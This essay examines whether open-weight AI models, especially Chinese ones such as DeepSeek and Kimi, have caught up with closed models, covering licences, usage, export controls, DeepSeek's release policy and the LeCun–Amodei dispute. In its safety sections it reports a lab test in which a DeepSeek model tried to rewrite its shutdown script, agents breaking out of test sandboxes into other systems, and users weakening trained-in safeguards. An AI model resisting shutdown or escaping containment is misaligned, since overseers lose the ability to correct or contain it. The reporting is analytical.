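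Muse Spark Open is less open than R1. Lambert notes that companies earning more than $20 million a month must get a separate licence from Meta, and that products built on the model must display "Built with Muse". DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such terms. Meta also kept its best model closed. Days before releasing Muse Spark Open, it announced Muse Wonder, a proprietary model that Lambert ranks behind only Anthropic's on traditional benchmarks.

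Meta's claim to the best American open model lasted less than seven weeks, until Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Raschka's index puts Ergo at 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days before 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind closed models on the same date, so the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. Amazon's results show that Ergo did better than Kimi on the company's own tasks. China still leads in open models, but no longer by much, and its lead depended partly on American companies choosing not to compete.

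### Which models people use

Open models have done much better if "surpassing" means winning users. Cloutier and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, another Chinese open model, can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its money. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

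They also wrote that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is an exaggeration. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, built DeepSeek's technology into its main consumer products soon after R1 came out, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Hugging Face also counts derivatives, the models that people make by retraining or modifying someone else's. By mid-2025 its site held more than 113,000 built on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Alibaba had overtaken Meta as the main source of models for other developers to build on. DeepSeek's number is low partly because few people can afford to retrain a model as large as R1, while Qwen comes in many small versions. DeepSeek was still the most followed organisation on the site.

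Usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, are favourable to both open models and China. Mozilla reports that eight of the service's ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. That month DeepSeek ended Google's 51-week run as the developer receiving the most requests. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around for models, and its figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly. They show what developers choose when switching is easy and price matters, and those developers make up a much smaller market than AI as a whole.

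In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. Developers most often blamed the cost of computing, and only 17 per cent complained that the models were not good enough.

Users also care which country a model comes from. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese ones are usually released earlier. If so, Chinese models became popular because they were better or cheaper than the Western alternatives, and they could lose some of that popularity as Meta, Amazon and others catch up.

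## Objections about national power and safety, and LeCun's replies

Critics dispute LeCun's last claim, that national rivalry was the wrong way to understand DeepSeek's success. They argue that leadership in AI brings military power, that governments and companies can stop the supply of open models, and that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. LeCun has a good reply to the danger of a few companies or governments controlling AI, but he has mostly dismissed the danger from the models themselves, for weak reasons.

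### Chips and military power

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models. The week after LeCun's post, he argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made it more important to keep advanced chips out of China.

Amodei first had to explain why a cheap Chinese model did not make chips matter less. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" nine to twelve months before January 2025, so a company matching it that month should have expected to pay a third or a quarter as much. DeepSeek's V3 was not as good as Sonnet, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower than Sonnet's would have been on trend. Sonnet probably cost no more than $48 million, which is eight times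 DeepSeek's $6 million, so V3's cost was at best in line with the trend.

The calculation covers V3, not R1. Amodei thought R1 essentially replicated o1, and he guessed that adding reasoning to V3 had been "very cheap". DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, which supports his guess. A commenter on a repost of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained without worked solutions. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered R1-Zero more important than R1.

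Amodei then argued that companies spend such savings on training bigger models, because more capable models are worth so much to them. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, he wrote, it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and might take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If China did not have the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they could use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

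Amodei thought export controls would decide between those two outcomes, and that DeepSeek was not evidence that they were failing. The company reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion. He thought a country could hide purchases of that size but would struggle to hide purchases of $10 billion or $100 billion.

This is a serious answer to LeCun's "everyone can profit from it". Amodei did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But an army gains little from a free model if its opponent has a much better one. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei added that whether China released its models was "irrelevant" to this danger. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trained in secret and gave only to the army and security services. LeCun's January post was about models the public can use, so it does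 not address that case.

Amodei has a commercial interest in slowing Chinese competitors, and events have not clearly supported his argument. By December 2026 the best public Chinese model was only about three months behind the best American one, despite years of chip controls. Amodei says smuggling and large-scale distillation let Chinese companies partly evade the controls, and that distillation can bring them within a few months of the frontier but not past it. He may be right, but a three-month lead is a weak basis for a lasting military advantage.

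### Competing with China through open models

People can believe in a race with China without opposing open models. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took the rivalry as seriously as Amodei did. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, he warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could have the effect of Sputnik if Washington did not adapt. He also thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the release of R1 and three other models before the Lunar New Year, though he offered no evidence beyond the timing.

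As a remedy, Atalan proposed tax credits or faster write-offs for companies that invest in open-source AI, so that start-ups could build on proven models instead of training their own. He also disagreed with Amodei about chips, and wanted narrower export controls with better enforcement because he thought engineers who cannot buy the best chips find other ways to make progress. But he conceded that the controls would probably stop China from serving its models to the whole world, because running them takes so much computing. LeCun had also cited the computing needed to run models when he defended American spending on data centres.

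Alex Rampell of a16z, Andreessen's firm, made the nationalist case for openness. He wrote that whoever controls AI will control the answers to questions such as what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square killings. He argued that the Biden administration had worried about China copying American open models, and that DeepSeek had reversed the roles. He still concluded, in a piece a16z published, that America must embrace "open innovation" to win the race. a16z stands to gain from cheap models because it invests in start-ups, though that does not make the argument wrong.

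Atalan and Rampell accepted the view of AI as a national contest, which LeCun had dismissed, and supported open models as a way for America to win. They are therefore less dependable allies than LeCun might like, because they could reasonably change their minds if openness seemed to be helping China more.

### Governments and companies that can change course

In July 2026 the American government came close to restricting open models. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which was cheaper than the American closed models and nearly as good. Parts of the Trump administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and Kimi K3's release revived their efforts, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating whether to intervene. The administration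 considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for now after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting.

The best-known objection was an open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

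Much of the letter resembles LeCun's own arguments. The signatories wrote that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. But they made the case in national terms, as the title suggests, and warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They did not mention China or any Chinese company, although the threat to Chinese models was the reason for the letter's timing. LeCun's side prevailed that summer, partly by arguing in the national terms he had rejected.

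The government remained willing to act against Chinese developers. It began to treat small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The letter's signatories had drawn a similar distinction. In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for cooperation with AI developers. One lobbyist told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The omission therefore left Washington's policy on Chinese models undecided.

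Beijing may also restrict open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on AI technology that would cover open weights. China's lead in open models would then depend on Beijing's permission to publish them. Such a rule could damage LeCun's cause more than an American ban, which would stop American companies from using the models but leave everyone else free to download them.

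DeepSeek itself set conditions on openness on December 3, when it published a 12-page policy summary that requires separate approvals for putting a model online and releasing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company said it would continue to release open weights, which it credited with speeding up research and letting outsiders inspect its models. But it will now give each new model one of three ratings in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

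| Rating | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open model, weaker than the leading closed ones | An analysis of how near the model comes to set danger limits, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
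| L3 | As strong as the leading closed models, or stronger | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below those limits |

An open model that surpassed the closed ones in any of these areas, as LeCun said open models were doing, would be rated L3, so DeepSeek would be most reluctant to release the kind of model that would prove him right. DeepSeek also compares its models with other open models, so its rules depend on what competitors release. If another company releases a stronger one, a DeepSeek model that would have needed special approval no longer does. Withholding a weaker model protects nobody once a stronger one is available, but this approach lets the least cautious developer set the standard.

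It is hard to say how strictly DeepSeek will apply the policy, because the ratings rest on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and the company has not promised to publish its full analyses of the strongest models. It says separate teams will handle safety evaluations and releases. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as safety and legal. By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and readers were relying on saved copies, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Guancha also reported that Alibaba and Tencent had announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

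None of these decisions can take R1 out of circulation, because millions of people could already have copies and neither government can collect them. "Everyone can profit from it" is therefore a safe claim about models already released. Whether it stays true for future models depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away expensive work, and on the two governments letting them.

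### Models that nobody can recall

The permanence of an open release protects open models from governments, but it is also the main safety objection to them. Guancha's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) recounts that Amodei raised this objection before the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. He told the senators that a company running its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user and change what the model will do, but can do none of these things after an uncontrolled release.

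Supporters of open weights do not dispute this. The signatories of the July letter wrote that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Some safeguards are filters on the company's own servers that check requests and answers, so the downloaded model does not include them. The developer trains other safeguards into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon, but a user with the weights can weaken these with further training.

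The safety organisation Concordia AI found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40 per cent of trials without the server filters and in 12 per cent with them. People who run the downloaded weights have no such filters unless they add their own. This was a laboratory test of one behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would cause harm in ordinary use. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without the filters before any release of weights.

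Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because both sides agree that advanced models can help attackers. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability, which can be read as a warning period. When a closed model first becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw, its owner can restrict access and alert the companies at risk. About half a year later, an open model can do the same, and attackers can run it unmonitored. Half a year is enough to fix a known flaw in well-maintained software, but it may be too short for a hospital or a water company with old equipment. The lag is also an average, and the next release could shorten it.

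The July signatories argued that openness helps here, because defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and repair flaws first. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that intruders can breach the companies running them. These are good points about software. Amodei replied in his July statement that the opposite was at least as likely, using biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years, even for defenders with the same model.

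Amodei proposed mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in every country including China, rather than a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely culprits. DeepSeek's policy also involves testing before release, but DeepSeek wrote the rules and judges the results itself. What such tests would find remains an open question between Amodei and the signatories, and neither has shown whether the overall balance favours attackers or defenders.

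### LeCun's replies

On 22 November 2026, LeCun answered Amodei's Senate testimony by attacking his motives. Replying on X to a post that shared the video, he wrote that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers". He claimed the aim was to have open models made illegal so that Amodei "would stay in control", and he called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

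The reference to GPT-2 has some merit. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version of the model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news in bulk. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of its texts out of ten. A version half the size, which OpenAI had released that August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91, Guancha reports. Holding back the larger version had evidently prevented very little. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence when a company calls its own model dangerous, but the models of 2026 can do far more than write a plausible news story, so the GPT-2 case is not evidence about them.

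The charge that Amodei wants to outlaw open models conflicts with his statement four months earlier that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". LeCun could argue that mandatory testing would have the same effect as a ban. If a model failed because users could strip out its safeguards, its developer could perhaps still offer it as a closed service but could not release the weights. That would be a substantial objection to Amodei's proposal, and a better one than an accusation about his motives. Even if Amodei is protecting his business, it is still true that nobody can recall a released model, as companies that support open weights also say.

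LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. Earlier in the year, AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run such tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Poor engineering probably did contribute, but this explanation makes it harder to argue for releasing powerful agents. If safety depends on how well people build the environment around a model, it matters who is running the model. Some of the world's best-funded laboratories built sandboxes that leaked, and thousands of people who download a model's weights are unlikely to do better.

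He is much more convincing about control. In June 2026 the US government briefly blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos 5. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, LeCun called this fundamentally wrong and compared it to banning the printing press to keep people ignorant (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). A European company that relied on those models lost them because of a decision in Washington, but it could have carried on working if it had run an open model on its own machines.

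This also points to a gap in Amodei's argument about national power. He wrote of a lead for "the US and its allies", but a block on foreigners applies to allies as well. Open weights give other countries some protection against being cut off by either the United States or China. The protection is limited, because open models are months behind the best closed ones and a country still needs chips to run them. Open weights also do nothing about a secret Chinese military model, and criminals can use them too, since no government can cut anyone off from a model they have already downloaded.
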